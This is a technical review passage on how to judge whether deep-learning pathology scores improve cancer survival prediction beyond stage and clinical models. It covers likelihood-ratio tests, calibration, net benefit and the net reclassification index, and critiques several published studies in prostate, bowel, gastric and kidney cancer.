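Many papers split the score into high and low risk before fitting the Cox model. Royston and Altman (2013), in *External validation of a Cox prognostic model*, note that this wastes information, and they list data-dependent cut-offs among the reasons models perform poorly in new patients. The problem is worst when researchers choose the cut-off in the test cohort. If they try every cut-off between the 10th and 90th percentiles and keep the one with the smallest P value, a score unrelated to survival will reach P < 0.05 in roughly 40% of cohorts instead of 5%. This search also exaggerates the hazard ratio of a score that does predict survival.

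An "independent" factor is independent only of the other variables in the model. *Eleven immune-gene pairs signature associated with TP53 predicting the overall survival* tested a gastric cancer gene score in five cohorts. In two of them, the score was an independent factor only when the researchers left TNM stage out of the adjusted model.

Coarse stage groups cause a subtler version of the problem. In the invented cohort of 100 patients, 3 of 20 patients in one stage III substage died within five years, as did 12 of 30 in the other. A slide score that was high for patients in the second substage and low for everyone else would have an adjusted hazard ratio of about 3.1 in a Cox model that distinguishes only stage II from stage III, but it would add nothing to a model with the substages. Grade is probably the most important variable to include when testing a slide score, because the two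 are likely to overlap.

Adding covariates can also shrink the cohort, because standard software drops every patient who lacks any one of them. If ten covariates are each missing in 5% of patients, independently of each other, only about 60% of the cohort remains. *Assessing Performance and Clinical Usefulness in Prediction Models With Survival Outcomes* (McLernon, Giardiello and colleagues, 2022) cautions against excluding these patients and against coding "missing" as a separate category. It describes multiple imputation as often adequate. This method fills each gap several times with plausible values based on the patient's other data, then combines the results.

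Finally, a single hazard ratio assumes that the score's effect stays constant over time. If a score tripled the hazard for the first two years and had no effect afterwards, the Cox model would give a hazard ratio between 1 and 3, and it would be higher in a hospital with short follow-up than in one with long follow-up. McLernon's group tested the assumption in a model for 2,982 women who had breast cancer surgery in Rotterdam and found a significant departure (P = 0.001). The group plotted the coefficients over time, judged the departure weak and kept the model. That was reasonable, because with 1,275 events even a small departure can be significant. If the effect clearly fades, researchers should report separate hazard ratios for early and late follow-up.

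### Comparing models with and without the score

A more direct test of added value uses two nested models, one with stage and the other routine variables, and one with the same variables plus the score. The likelihood of a model measures how probable the observed data are under it. The likelihood-ratio test uses this statistic:

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with the score − log-likelihood without it)

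If the log-likelihoods are −1,200 with the added variable and −1,204 without it, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 8, which corresponds to P = 0.005 for one added variable. In *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, Cook makes this test the first criterion because a marker that cannot improve the likelihood is unlikely to matter clinically. She adds that a significant improvement may still be too small to influence decisions.

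The C-index or AUC often barely moves when a significant marker joins a good model, as happened when Grisi's group added its slide score to CAPRA-S in Cologne. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the existing model's index and the new score are unrelated to each other, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread in patients with and without the event. If d₁ and d₂ are the gaps between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations, then:

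AUC of the combined model = Φ(√(d₁² + d₂²) / √2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a new score with an AUC of 0.60 on its own would raise a model's AUC from 0.66 to 0.69, or from 0.75 to 0.76, but by less than 0.005 if the model started at 0.90. In all three cases, each standard deviation increase in the score multiplies the odds of the event by 1.43.

This leads to papers in which the marker is significant and the gain in AUC is not. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, cite a study in which body mass index was a significant predictor of high-grade prostate cancer (P = 0.001), but the AUC rose only from 0.718 to 0.725 (P = 0.6). They then simulated cohorts of 500 patients. When the marker was useless, the likelihood-ratio test gave a false positive in about 5% of cohorts, as expected, and DeLong's test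 in less than 1%. In one setting with a modestly useful marker, the likelihood-ratio test detected it in 60% of cohorts and DeLong's test in 10%. They concluded that researchers should test the marker once, in the regression model, and use the change in AUC only to describe how much the marker improves prediction.

Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, objected that these simulations misuse DeLong's method. Vickers's group had suspected that the problem came from fitting the models and comparing their AUCs in the same patients. On either view, researchers shouldn't run DeLong's test on a combined model they have just fitted to the test cohort. If they fixed both models beforehand, the paired tests for AUCs work as usual.

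### Refitting on the test cohort

Refitting on the test cohort also exaggerates the gain. When researchers estimate the weights of stage and score in the validation patients, the weights fit chance patterns in those patients as well as real effects. Adding a variable can never lower the likelihood of the fitted model, so even a column of random numbers would seem to help a little. The chi-squared distribution in the likelihood-ratio test allows for this, but a C-index calculated in the same patients is not corrected for it.

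This matters more in smaller cohorts. McLernon's group measured the excess, called optimism, by refitting the model in each of 500 bootstrap samples and comparing its performance there with that in the original patients. With 2,982 women and only three predictors, the correction lowered the C-index from 0.682 to 0.681. The C-index would fall far more for a combination fitted to 100 patients with 20 events.

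The better method is to fix the combined model's weights in the development cohort and apply them unchanged. The network's scores should come from cross-validation, because a network usually predicts outcomes too well for its own training patients, and the combined model would then give its score too much weight. Researchers also have to treat both models alike, because if they refit the combined model in the new hospital but take the stage model from older data, part of the apparent gain comes from the refitting.

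### Calibration

A hazard ratio only compares patients with each other. To estimate one patient's risk, doctors also need the baseline survival S₀(t), the survival curve of a patient whose prognostic index (PI) is zero:

risk by time t = 1 − S₀(t)^exp(PI)

McLernon's Rotterdam model uses tumour size, number of affected nodes and grade as predictors, and its baseline survival without recurrence at five years is 0.804. A woman with a small, lower-grade tumour and no affected nodes has a prognostic index of zero, so her five-year risk of recurrence or death is 19.6%. A grade 3 tumour of 21 to 50 mm with no affected nodes gives an index of 0.70, which doubles the hazard and raises the risk to 36%. Royston and Altman note that papers on Cox models almost never publish the baseline survival. Without it, other hospitals can check how well a model ranks patients by risk but not whether its absolute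 risks are accurate.

The simplest calibration check is the ratio of the observed event rate to the average predicted risk. Researchers estimate the observed rate with the Kaplan–Meier method to account for censoring. When McLernon's group applied the Rotterdam model to 686 German women, the average predicted risk was 50% and the observed rate was 51%, a ratio of 1.02. The calibration intercept also measures whether predictions are right on average, but on the scale of the prognostic index. It is zero if they are right and negative if they are too high.

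The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are spread too widely. It is the coefficient from a new Cox model fitted in the test patients with the original prognostic index as the only predictor. The slope was 1.06 in the German women, close to the ideal of 1. With a slope of 0.5, a predicted fourfold difference in hazard between two patients would really be only twofold. Overfitted models typically have a slope below 1.

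A calibration curve can show errors that a good intercept and slope miss, such as a model overestimating the lowest and highest risks and underestimating those in between. To draw one at five years with censored data, McLernon's group fitted a second, flexible Cox model in the new patients, using the original model's predicted risk as the predictor. They then plotted the second model's five-year risks against the original's. Points below the diagonal represent patients whose risk the original model overestimated.

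A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose developers train a model in a cohort where 30% of patients die within five years, and a hospital uses it for patients of whom 15% die. If the difference comes from something the model doesn't include, such as better treatment, the model will still predict 30% on average, so the ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 0.5. The baseline hazard in the new hospital is 46% of the original, so a patient with a predicted risk of 40% has a real risk of about 21%, and a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a real risk of about 10%. The C-index doesn't change because the order of the patients stays the same.

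A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10% would then treat patients whose real risk is only about 5%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, found that a model for ovarian tumours underestimated risk instead. It had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 new patients, but 23% more of the tumours were malignant than it predicted.

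Royston and Altman consider poor ranking a more serious failing than poor calibration, because recalibration can't correct ranking. But for a five-year endpoint, recalibration requires local patients with about five years of follow-up, and researchers should check the recalibrated model in other patients. Höhn's bowel cancer models needed strong recalibration in two of three external cohorts, so they would not have been ready for use in those two.

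### Net benefit

Net benefit estimates whether a rule leads to better treatment decisions by counting the patients whom it selects for treatment. True positives are selected patients who would have relapsed, and false positives are selected patients who would not:

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / all patients, with w = threshold / (1 − threshold)

The threshold is the lowest risk at which treatment seems worthwhile. A doctor with a threshold of 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for every patient treated who would have relapsed, so each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. Van Calster's group argues that the threshold should come from medical considerations. Choosing the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity weights them equally and implicitly sets the threshold at the event rate, whatever the benefits and harms of the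 treatment.

Consider 1,000 patients, of whom 200 relapse. A rule based on stage selects 550 patients and catches 175 of the relapses. A rule based on the slide score selects 600 and catches 190. At a threshold of 10%:

- treating everyone gives (200 − 800/9)/1,000 = 0.111
- the stage rule gives (175 − 375/9)/1,000 = 0.133
- the score rule gives (190 − 410/9)/1,000 = 0.144

Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero. The score's net benefit is 0.011 higher than that of stage, which is equivalent to treating 11 more patients per 1,000 who would have relapsed, with no additional unnecessary treatment, or to avoiding 100 unnecessary treatments per 1,000 patients without missing any more relapses. A hospital must score about 90 patients for each net true positive gained, and can weigh that gain against the cost of scanning and analysing 90 slides.

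The advantage depends on the threshold. The next table keeps the same patients in each rule's high-risk group and changes only the weight w.

| Threshold | Treat everyone | Stage rule | Score rule | Score minus stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.158 | 0.155 | 0.168 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.011 |
| 20% | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.088 | 0.006 |
| 30% | −0.143 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

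At a 5% threshold, unnecessary treatment matters so little that treating everyone is better than using stage. As the threshold rises, the score rule's 35 additional false positives weigh more heavily against its 15 additional true positives. The two rules are equal at 30%, and above that stage is better. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest reading the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference". If the model outputs a risk for each patient instead of a fixed high or low label, the selected group also changes with the threshold.

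Researchers should agree on the range of thresholds with clinicians before they look at the curve. For the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. A range that wide would include both the score's largest advantage over stage in the table and thresholds at which stage is better.

In this example the score replaces stage. To test added value, researchers would compare a model containing stage and the other routine variables with the same model plus the score. With censored data, they estimate the number of true positives from the Kaplan–Meier relapse rate in the selected group. A five-year rate of 31.8% among 550 selected patients gives the 175 true positives in the example. The advantage of 0.011 depends on only 15 additional relapses caught, so it would be quite uncertain in a real cohort.

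Different tests of added value can give different results, as they did in McLernon's breast cancer study. The study added the progesterone receptor, a protein measured in the tumour, to the Rotterdam model. The marker's adjusted hazard ratio between women at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 1.46 (interval 1.27 to 1.68). In the German women, it raised the five-year AUC from 0.678 to 0.704. But at a 23% risk threshold for chemotherapy, net benefit was 0.362 without the marker, the same as treating everyone, and 0.359 with it. The likely reason is that half of these women relapsed or died within five years, so few had a predicted risk below 23% with or without the marker. In a cohort with lower risks, the same marker might have changed more decisions.

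### The net reclassification improvement

Many papers report added value as a net reclassification improvement (NRI), also called the net reclassification index. It counts patients who move to a higher or lower risk category when the new marker joins the model:

NRI = [P(up | event) − P(down | event)] + [P(down | no event) − P(up | no event)]

Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, make a detailed case against the net reclassification index (NRI). Papers often describe the NRI as a percentage of patients, but it is the sum of two differences, one for patients with the event and one for patients without it, and has a maximum of 2. It gives the two groups equal weight, however rare the event is. In a study of 5,878 people, adding a coronary calcium scan to a heart disease model gave an NRI of 0.164 at a cut-off of 10%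 risk, the sum of 0.191 for people with an event and −0.027 for people without one. Because only 3.6% of people had an event, adding the scan moved more people into the wrong category than into the right one, a net 2% of the whole group.

The category-free NRI counts any change in predicted risk, however small. In the heart study, 53% of the people without an event had a new risk within 1% of the old one, and all of these changes counted. The category-free NRI also doesn't account for how good the existing model is. Kerr's group shows a marker with an NRI of 0.622 whether the old model has an AUC of 0.5 or 0.99, although a model with an AUC of 0.99 leaves almost nothing to improve.

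The NRI has a more serious fault when models are miscalibrated. Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, showed that the NRI is likely to be positive for a marker with no predictive information, even in a large independent test set. *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* reports a simulation in which even the model that generated the data seemed to improve without added information. Pepe's group found that miscalibration cannot inflate measures based on the ROC curve or net benefit in this way. The fault matters particularly for slide scores because they are often miscalibrated in a new hospital.

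The developers of the NRI have defended it. In *Extensions of net reclassification improvement calculations to measure usefulness of new biomarkers* (2011), Pencina, D'Agostino and Steyerberg adapted it to censored data, argued that the category-free version makes studies easier to compare, and showed how to include misclassification costs. In *Net reclassification index at event rate* (2016), Pencina, Steyerberg and D'Agostino showed that with a single cut-off at the event rate, the NRI equals the gain in maximum standardised net benefit (net benefit divided by the event rate), where each model's maximum is taken over all thresholds. But doctors would rarely use the event rate as their threshold. In Cook's example, a study of women with an average ten-year cardiovascular risk of 3%, that cut-off would label 28% of them high risk, although the guideline threshold for statins was 7.5%.

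Cook still sees a use for reclassification tables if researchers define clinically meaningful categories in advance and report patients with and without the event separately. She also relays the suggestion to recalibrate both models before judging a single marker in new patients, which addresses the fault that Pepe's group found.

With two categories and the right weights, the NRI equals the change in net benefit. In the example of 1,000 patients, the score rule selects 15 more of the 200 patients who relapse, a gain of 0.075, and 35 more of the 800 who don't, a loss of 0.044. The ordinary NRI is therefore 0.031, even though 20 more patients are in the wrong group. Multiplying the gain by the 20% who relapse, and the loss by the 80% who don't and by the weight of one ninth, gives 0.015 − 0.004 = 0.011 again. Readers can do this calculation for any paper that reports the event rate, the threshold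 and both parts of a two-category NRI.

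## Retrospective studies that develop a score and report a win over stage

In most studies that claim a slide-based score outperforms stage, a team takes stored slides from patients whose outcomes are known, trains a network on some of them and compares its score with stage in the others. Many teams add a second cohort, often a public one such as TCGA. This design is quick because nobody has to wait years for new patients to relapse. But the team chooses the patients, the comparator and the cut-offs when the outcomes are already on file, and those choices can determine whether the score outperforms stage.

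### Two early studies from Google

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning-based survival prediction for multiple cancer types using histopathology images*, used TCGA patients with ten types of cancer. They assigned half to training, a quarter to tuning the network's settings and a quarter to testing. Of the 1,216 test patients, 284 died of their cancer. The comparator was a Cox model of stage, age and sex. Many cancer types had too few patients for a separate term per stage, so they coded stage as a number from 1 to 4, which assumes that the hazard rises by the same factor from each stage to the next.

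To measure added value, the group predicted each test patient's risk with a Cox model fitted to all the other test patients, which avoids most of the optimistic bias from refitting. They calculated the C-index using only pairs of patients with the same type of cancer. Otherwise, a score could get a higher C-index just by assigning more risk to patients with ovarian cancer than to those with breast cancer, which is less deadly.

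A year later, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a new score on 3,652 patients with stage II or III bowel cancer from the Medical University of Graz. They tested it on 1,239 other patients from the same period, 1984 to 2007, and on 738 from 2008 to 2013. The comparison model was stronger this time. It included separate T and N categories, grade, age, sex, surgical margins, and lymphatic and venous invasion, and the group fixed its weights in the tuning patients.

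The next table gives the results of both studies. For bowel cancer, the clinical model's figures come from subtracting the reported gain from the combined result.

| Test patients and measure | Score alone | Clinical model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cancers, C-index | 0.611 | 0.669 | 0.706 |
| Ten cancers, five-year AUC | 0.643 | 0.637 | 0.701 |
| Bowel cancer 1984–2007, five-year AUC | 0.698 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
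| Bowel cancer 2008–2013, five-year AUC | 0.686 | 0.683 | 0.721 |

On its own, the score did not clearly outperform the clinical model in either study. Its largest lead was 0.020, well within the uncertainty of its own AUC (0.660 to 0.729), and its C-index was clearly lower than the clinical model's in the ten-cancer study. There is better evidence that adding the score to the clinical model helps, as it raised the C-index across the ten cancers by 0.037 (interval 0.010 to 0.065).

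The adjusted hazard ratio in the ten-cancer study is 1.58 in the abstract but 1.48 in the results, both with an interval of 1.28 to 1.70. The midpoint of that interval on the logarithmic scale is about 1.48, so the 1.58 is almost certainly a mistake.

The gain also varied widely between cancers. It was 0.119 in colon cancer, but this depends on 13 deaths among 103 patients. In kidney cancer the clinical model already had a C-index of 0.857, and the score added 0.002. In the paper's 2019 preprint, only three of the stomach cancer test patients were known to have survived five years, and the score's AUC for that cancer was 0.28, with an interval from 0 to 0.66.

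The training and test patients in the ten-cancer study came from the same collection, so the network could also have used staining patterns particular to each hospital. In Graz, one university supplied every slide and scanned them all on the same model of scanner. The 2008–2013 cohort does provide a test over time. According to the 2020 preprint of the bowel cancer paper, stage II patients in that cohort were more often over 80 (26% against 16%) and had more T4 tumours (18% against 9%), yet the score's AUC hardly changed. Wulczyn's group acknowledges that cohorts from other places are still needed.

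Tumour depth does not explain the score's performance in Graz, because the score did similarly well among T3 tumours alone. But the clinical model it was compared with relied on some outdated staging, with 14% of the stage III patients in the older cohort recorded as N3, a category no longer used for bowel cancer. N3 patients had about the same adjusted hazard as N1 and N2 patients (1.85, 1.89 and 2.03 relative to N0), so the N categories barely separated patients with affected nodes by risk. Recoding everyone by the number of affected nodes might have made the clinical model harder to beat.

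### What the later scores were compared with

In *DeepRisk network*, Tian, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained a score on slides from 1,120 gastric cancer patients at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. The score had a C-index of 0.84 for overall survival in cross-validation, and the group reports that it was superior to TNM stage (P < 0.0001). However, their Cox model used only two levels of stage, I–II and III–IV, and according to the methods section, they divided patients by stage into the same two groups. If they also used these groups in the C-index comparison, stage I and stage II patients were treated as the same, and the score outperformed a much weaker version of staging than the one doctors use.

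The P value is also hard to interpret because the methods section describes 1,000 bootstrap samples but not the test that compared the predictors. If researchers treat bootstrap results as independent observations, they can make almost any difference significant by drawing more samples. The paired bootstrap avoids this problem.

It is also unclear whether the DeepRisk score that was compared with stage included age and sex. Tian's group reports a C-index of 0.828 for slides alone and 0.856 for slides combined with age and sex. The 0.84 in the comparison with stage matches neither, so part of the lead may come from age, which a doctor already knows. To show added value, the group relied on the category-free NRI, which can be positive even for a useless marker.

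A kidney study that used a finer comparator got a different result, with TNM stage predicting outcomes better than the deep-learning score. Xiong, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence empowers full-stack histopathological diagnosis and prognosis of renal cell tumor*, analysed slides from 7,033 patients, and three pathologists reassigned every patient's stage under the 2017 AJCC manual. The abstract reports that the score outperformed grade, and for recurrence-free survival in held-back patients its C-index was 0.740, against 0.692 for grade. Xiong's group explains the better performance of stage by noting that it includes information a tissue image cannot show, such as tumour size. The score remained significant after adjustment for stage, grade and two other tissue features, which suggests that it adds value but does not show how much.

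Grade was not an entirely fair comparator either, because pathologists have validated it only for clear cell and papillary kidney cancer, and the study applied it to other types too. Among patients with clear cell or papillary cancer, the score still led for recurrence (0.718 against 0.661), but its lead for overall survival was only 0.010.

SurvFinder, a system for stage II bowel cancer, finds tertiary lymphoid structures, which are clusters of immune cells in and around a tumour, and calculates a risk from their size, position and maturity. In *Multiview deep-learning-enabled histopathology for prognostic and therapeutic stratification*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared it with 14 conventional risk factors instead of stage groups, because every patient was in the same group. The factors included the number of lymph nodes examined, tumour budding (small clusters of cancer cells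 at the tumour's edge) and mismatch repair, a DNA repair function that some tumours have lost.

Zhao's group measured an ordinary AUROC for relapse as a yes-or-no outcome and compared AUROCs with DeLong's test. It reports an adjusted hazard ratio of 8.23 (5.43 to 12.47) between high- and low-risk patients in the development hospital. The group set the cut-off between high and low risk separately in each cohort, at the point where the false-positive and false-negative rates were equal. This used the test patients' own outcomes, so the hazard ratio is probably too high. A single cut-off taken from the development hospital also separated the groups in every cohort, so the separation does not depend on setting a cut-off for each cohort.

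### Results outside the development hospital

| Study | Comparator | Patients from the development sources | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, gastric cancer | Stage I–II or III–IV, and other factors | C-index 0.84 | 0.74 in TCGA, 0.67 in tissue microarrays |
| Xiong and colleagues, kidney tumours | TNM stage and grade | C-index 0.740 | 0.735 at Huadong Hospital |
| Zhao and colleagues, stage II bowel cancer | 14 risk factors | AUROC 0.827 | 0.805, 0.805 and 0.712 |

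DeepRisk had the largest drop, with its adjusted hazard ratio falling from 5.41 in the development hospital to 1.76 in TCGA, where the interval only just excluded 1 (1.04 to 2.98). Tian's group still found it superior to stage in TCGA, using the same kind of test as before. The tissue microarrays contain only small cores of each tumour, so a lower C-index was to be expected. The cut-off was the median score in the development hospital and again in TCGA, so the study did not show whether one fixed cut-off would work in both.

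The kidney score still performed well, at 0.735, in 877 patients from Huadong Hospital. Most of the training patients came from Zhongshan, which, like Huadong, is a Fudan University hospital in Shanghai, so the change of setting was fairly small. Grade also performed almost the same in both cohorts.

SurvFinder reached an AUROC of 0.805 in two outside hospitals, but those cohorts were not completely untouched during development. To train the part of the system that recognises tissue types, Zhao's group annotated 120 slides from its own hospital and the two outside ones. The network could not have learned who relapsed from these tissue labels, but it could have become familiar with the outside hospitals' staining. The system also sorts immune structures by distance from the tumour. The distance ranges divide the structures in one outside cohort evenly, which suggests that the group set the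 ranges using that cohort.

In the fourth cohort, from TCGA, the AUROC was 0.712 (0.621 to 0.804). The patients came from a different collection and had an average of 2.4 slides each, compared with 4.7 in the development hospital, and the group applied looser exclusion rules. The study cannot show which of these differences caused the drop.

A model that combines slides with clinical data can still perform much worse in an external cohort. In *Artificial intelligence meets small cell lung cancer*, clinical data predicted long-term survival better than slides did (AUC 0.728 versus 0.673). Combining the two gave an AUC of 0.744 in the development cohort but only 0.604 in an external one.

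### Patients left out of the analysis

SurvFinder's AUROC of 0.827 is much higher than the 0.680 that Google's score had in stage II bowel cancer in Graz, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the endpoints and methods differed. Differences between the patients may also matter. Zhao's group excluded, among others, relapse-free patients with less than 24 months of follow-up, patients who died of causes unrelated to cancer, and patients with fewer than three usable slides or a missing value for any of the 14 risk factors. In total, the exclusions removed 12% of patients in the development hospital and 20% and 18% in the two outside hospitals.

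The 24-month rule depends on information that is not available on the day of surgery. It keeps a patient who relapsed after ten months but drops one who was still well at ten months and then stopped attending. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 patients relapse within two years and 80 relapse later, and that 200 of the 880 who are relapse-free at 23 months then stop attending. About 18 of those 200 would have relapsed later. If the score flags 80% of early relapses and 50% of late ones, its sensitivity is 68% in the full cohort and 70% after the exclusions. The exclusions also raise the share of patients who relapse from 20% to 23%.

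With losses of this size, the rule inflates the AUROC by only about 0.01 but distorts the absolute risk more. The effect would be larger if the patients lost to follow-up differed from the rest. Zhao's group included operations only up to the end of 2018, so almost all patients could have been followed for two years by publication. Those with shorter follow-up had probably moved to another hospital, become too ill to attend or lost contact for some other reason.

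Under the 24-month rule, a patient followed for 25 months and one followed for eight years both count as "no relapse", although the first may have relapsed in year three. These errors usually lower the AUROC. They may be worse in TCGA, where the group did not apply the rule and may have counted patients followed for only a few months as relapse-free. With censoring weights or a C-index, the group could have kept all of these patients. According to one passage in the methods, the survival analyses included relapse-free patients with less than 24 months of follow-up. This fits the exclusion rule only if the passage refers to the TCGA patients.

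Excluding patients who die of other causes also makes the task easier. If 180 of 1,000 patients relapse and 100 die of something else first, the risk of relapse is 18%, but it appears to be 20% after the 100 are removed. A tumour slide predicts these other deaths poorly, so removing them favours the slide score over a clinical model that includes age, at least for doctors who want to know how long the patient will live. In the Graz study, 10% of the validation patients died of other causes within five years. Wulczyn's group left them out of the five-year AUC but handled them better in the C-index and the Cox models, where it kept them as censored patients.

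The rule on slides restricts the result to patients with plenty of tissue. Zhao's group found that SurvFinder performed better with more slides per patient, so its AUROCs would probably be lower in a hospital that scans only one or two per patient. The number of available slides may also depend on tumour size. If it does, the rule changes the case mix too.

Selection by follow-up can be far more extreme. In *Predicting Grade and Patient Survival in Renal Cancer Using Machine Learning Analysis*, the researchers chose 35 TCGA patients who had died within five years and 35 who had lived longer, which fixed five-year mortality at 50%. Among the 520 patients with the same kidney cancer in Google's ten-cancer study, 21% died of the disease during follow-up. The researchers then chose cut-offs for two cell counts by maximising sensitivity plus specificity in the same 70 patients. Survival curves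 from such a sample can suggest a hypothesis, but cannot show what would happen in an ordinary group of patients.

Xiong's group selected patients by follow-up only in the training set. It labelled patients who relapsed as having a poor prognosis and those who stayed relapse-free for more than five years as having a good one, and left out the rest. Clean labels can help a network learn, and the selection does not directly affect the C-index in the test patients. The selection could still bias the network, because patients with more than five years of follow-up had their operations in the earlier years of the collection, while patients with a relapse could come from any year. If slides fade or the laboratory changes its stain, the network could learn to treat old-looking slides as a sign of a good outcome. Comparing scores across years of surgery among patients with the same outcome would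 reveal this.

### When almost every patient has the same stage

If everyone in a cohort has the same stage, stage has a C-index of exactly 0.5, and any informative score will do better. Subdividing the stage by T category may not help much. In the older Graz cohort, 546 of the 601 stage II patients had T3 tumours and 55 had T4 tumours, and 152 patients died of their cancer. If those deaths included 40% of the T4 patients and 24% of the T3 patients, the risk in T4 would be about 1.7 times as high, but T category would have an AUC of only 0.54. Even if all 55 T4 patients had died of their cancer, the AUC would be no more than 0.68, because 91% of patients are in the T3 category.

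In the Graz results, adding Google's score to the clinical model raised the five-year AUC in stage II by 0.120 in the older cohort and 0.085 in the newer one, but in stage III by only 0.065 and 0.022. The score alone had a barely higher AUC in stage II (0.680 and 0.663) than in stage III (0.655 in both cohorts). The gain was larger in stage II mainly because the clinical variables were less informative there.

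*Multi-task deep learning integrating pretreatment MRI and whole slide images* has the same limitation, because its patients all had locally advanced nasopharyngeal (upper throat) cancer and covered a narrow range of stages. In the external test set, TNM stage had a C-index of 0.553, against 0.690 for slides and 0.766 for slides combined with MRI. The combined model's lead over stage was significant in a paired bootstrap. The researchers describe this lead as a 27.8% improvement, which is the difference of 0.213 divided by their model's C-index. Dividing by stage's C-index would give 39%. Neither percentage means much, because the same model's lead would be smaller in a cohort with all stages.

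Prediction within a stage can still be useful, because the stage group cannot help doctors choose which stage II patients should have chemotherapy. The relevant comparison is therefore with the risk factors they already use within that stage, such as T4 depth or too few lymph nodes examined. Each of these is a yes/no factor, and the rare ones have a low AUROC for the same reason as T4 in Graz. SurvFinder's lead over individual factors is thus weak evidence, and a model that combines the factors is a much better test. Zhao's group built one and reports that adding the slide score to the clinical factors gave a higher AUROC than either alone in every cohort. This supports added value, subject to the exclusions.

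The group also examined whether the score could guide chemotherapy. In all three hospitals, high-risk patients relapsed less often if they received chemotherapy, and low-risk patients showed no significant benefit. But doctors chose who received it and may have favoured fitter patients. A test of whether the benefit differed between the risk groups was not significant in the development hospital, and was significant or nearly so in the other two. Zhao's group puts the death rate from chemotherapy at 0.5% to 1%. If it classified such deaths as unrelated to cancer, the exclusions also removed some of the treatment's harm from the comparison.

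## Frozen scores tested on patients from other hospitals

Grisi and colleagues tested their frozen prostate cancer scores in four cohorts and compared them with the clinical score CAPRA-S in each. Four colorectal cancer teams have also tested frozen models on patients from other countries, but they mostly adjusted for stage or used it as a model input, rather than comparing their models against it.

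### Slide scores and CAPRA-S in four prostate cohorts

Grisi's group trained its main models on 508 patients from Nijmegen and 298 from TCGA. Only 62 of the TCGA patients had relapsed. The group built four versions of the score, each on a different feature extractor. Each version averages the predictions of five networks, one per cross-validation fold. Averaging sometimes helped a great deal. In the Brazilian cohort, the five networks built on the extractor Virchow2 had a mean C-index of 0.621, but their averaged prediction reached 0.707.

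The test cohorts were 100 held-back patients from Nijmegen, 723 men from PLCO (an American cancer screening trial), 421 patients from Belo Horizonte and 330 from Cologne. In the table, the "best slide score" is whichever of the four versions did best in that cohort. The last two columns use the Virchow2 version for every cohort, because it had the highest C-index in cross-validation (0.749) and a team choosing one version before seeing any test results would have picked it.

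| Test cohort | CAPRA-S alone | Best slide score alone | CAPRA-S with Virchow2 score | Adjusted hazard ratio of Virchow2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijmegen | 0.725 | 0.767 | 0.774 | 1.61 (1.14 to 2.26) |
| United States (PLCO) | 0.761 | 0.711 | 0.765 | 1.25 (1.10 to 1.43) |
| Belo Horizonte | 0.772 | 0.707 | 0.779 | 1.02 (0.90 to 1.16) |
| Cologne | 0.747 | 0.735 | 0.760 | 1.52 (1.25 to 1.84) |

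Picking the best version separately in each cohort favours the slide scores, but they still outperformed CAPRA-S only at the home hospital. The group also trained versions on Nijmegen patients alone. One of these reached 0.742 in the United States, still below CAPRA-S.

Even the slide scores' lead in Nijmegen is uncertain. With 100 patients, the bootstrap interval for the difference between two of the slide scores ran from −0.124 to 0.115, so a lead of 0.042 over CAPRA-S could easily be chance. The group reports paired tests between feature extractors but none between a slide score and CAPRA-S. The Nijmegen comparison also favoured the slide scores because they were trained on patients from the same Dutch hospital, while all four cohorts were external for CAPRA-S, which other researchers developed. The Nijmegen tumour grades came from the original pathology reports, some from the 1990s, whereas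 pathologists regraded the PLCO tumours by current rules. Outdated grades may be one reason why CAPRA-S did worst in Nijmegen.

Up to 4 of the 12 CAPRA-S points come from PSA and the lymph nodes, which a slide of the tumour does not show.

Adding the slide score to CAPRA-S raised the C-index in every cohort, but the gains outside Nijmegen were small. In PLCO, the Virchow2 score had an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.25 (P < 0.001), but adding it to CAPRA-S raised the C-index only from 0.761 to 0.765. In Brazil, only one of the four versions, the one built on Prost40M, added statistically significant information.

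The C-index in Brazil rose even for the versions that added nothing significant. Part of the rise may be optimism from fitting the combined model in each test cohort, but ties probably matter too. CAPRA-S gives whole numbers from 0 to 12, so many patients share a value, and adding any continuous score, even with a tiny weight, puts them in some order. If 12% of the comparable pairs had equal CAPRA-S scores, ordering 56% of those pairs correctly would raise the C-index by 0.007, as much as the Virchow2 score did. Using the exact PSA value instead of its point category could break the same ties without scanning any slides.

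The abstract gives a range of 0.749 to 0.788 for the combined models. This is the range for the Prost40M version, which had the highest average in the test cohorts. The range for the Virchow2 version is 0.760 to 0.779. The difference is modest, but choosing a version by its test results uses the test patients for model selection, even if the model's weights never changed.

Clinical variables were also hard to outperform in a public competition. *CHIMERA Challenge* (Spaans, Chia and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams received MRI scans, slides and 13 clinical variables from 95 prostate cancer patients. Each team could submit one final algorithm for 149 hidden test patients, of whom 45 had relapsed. Models that used only the clinical variables had the highest C-index, 0.740.

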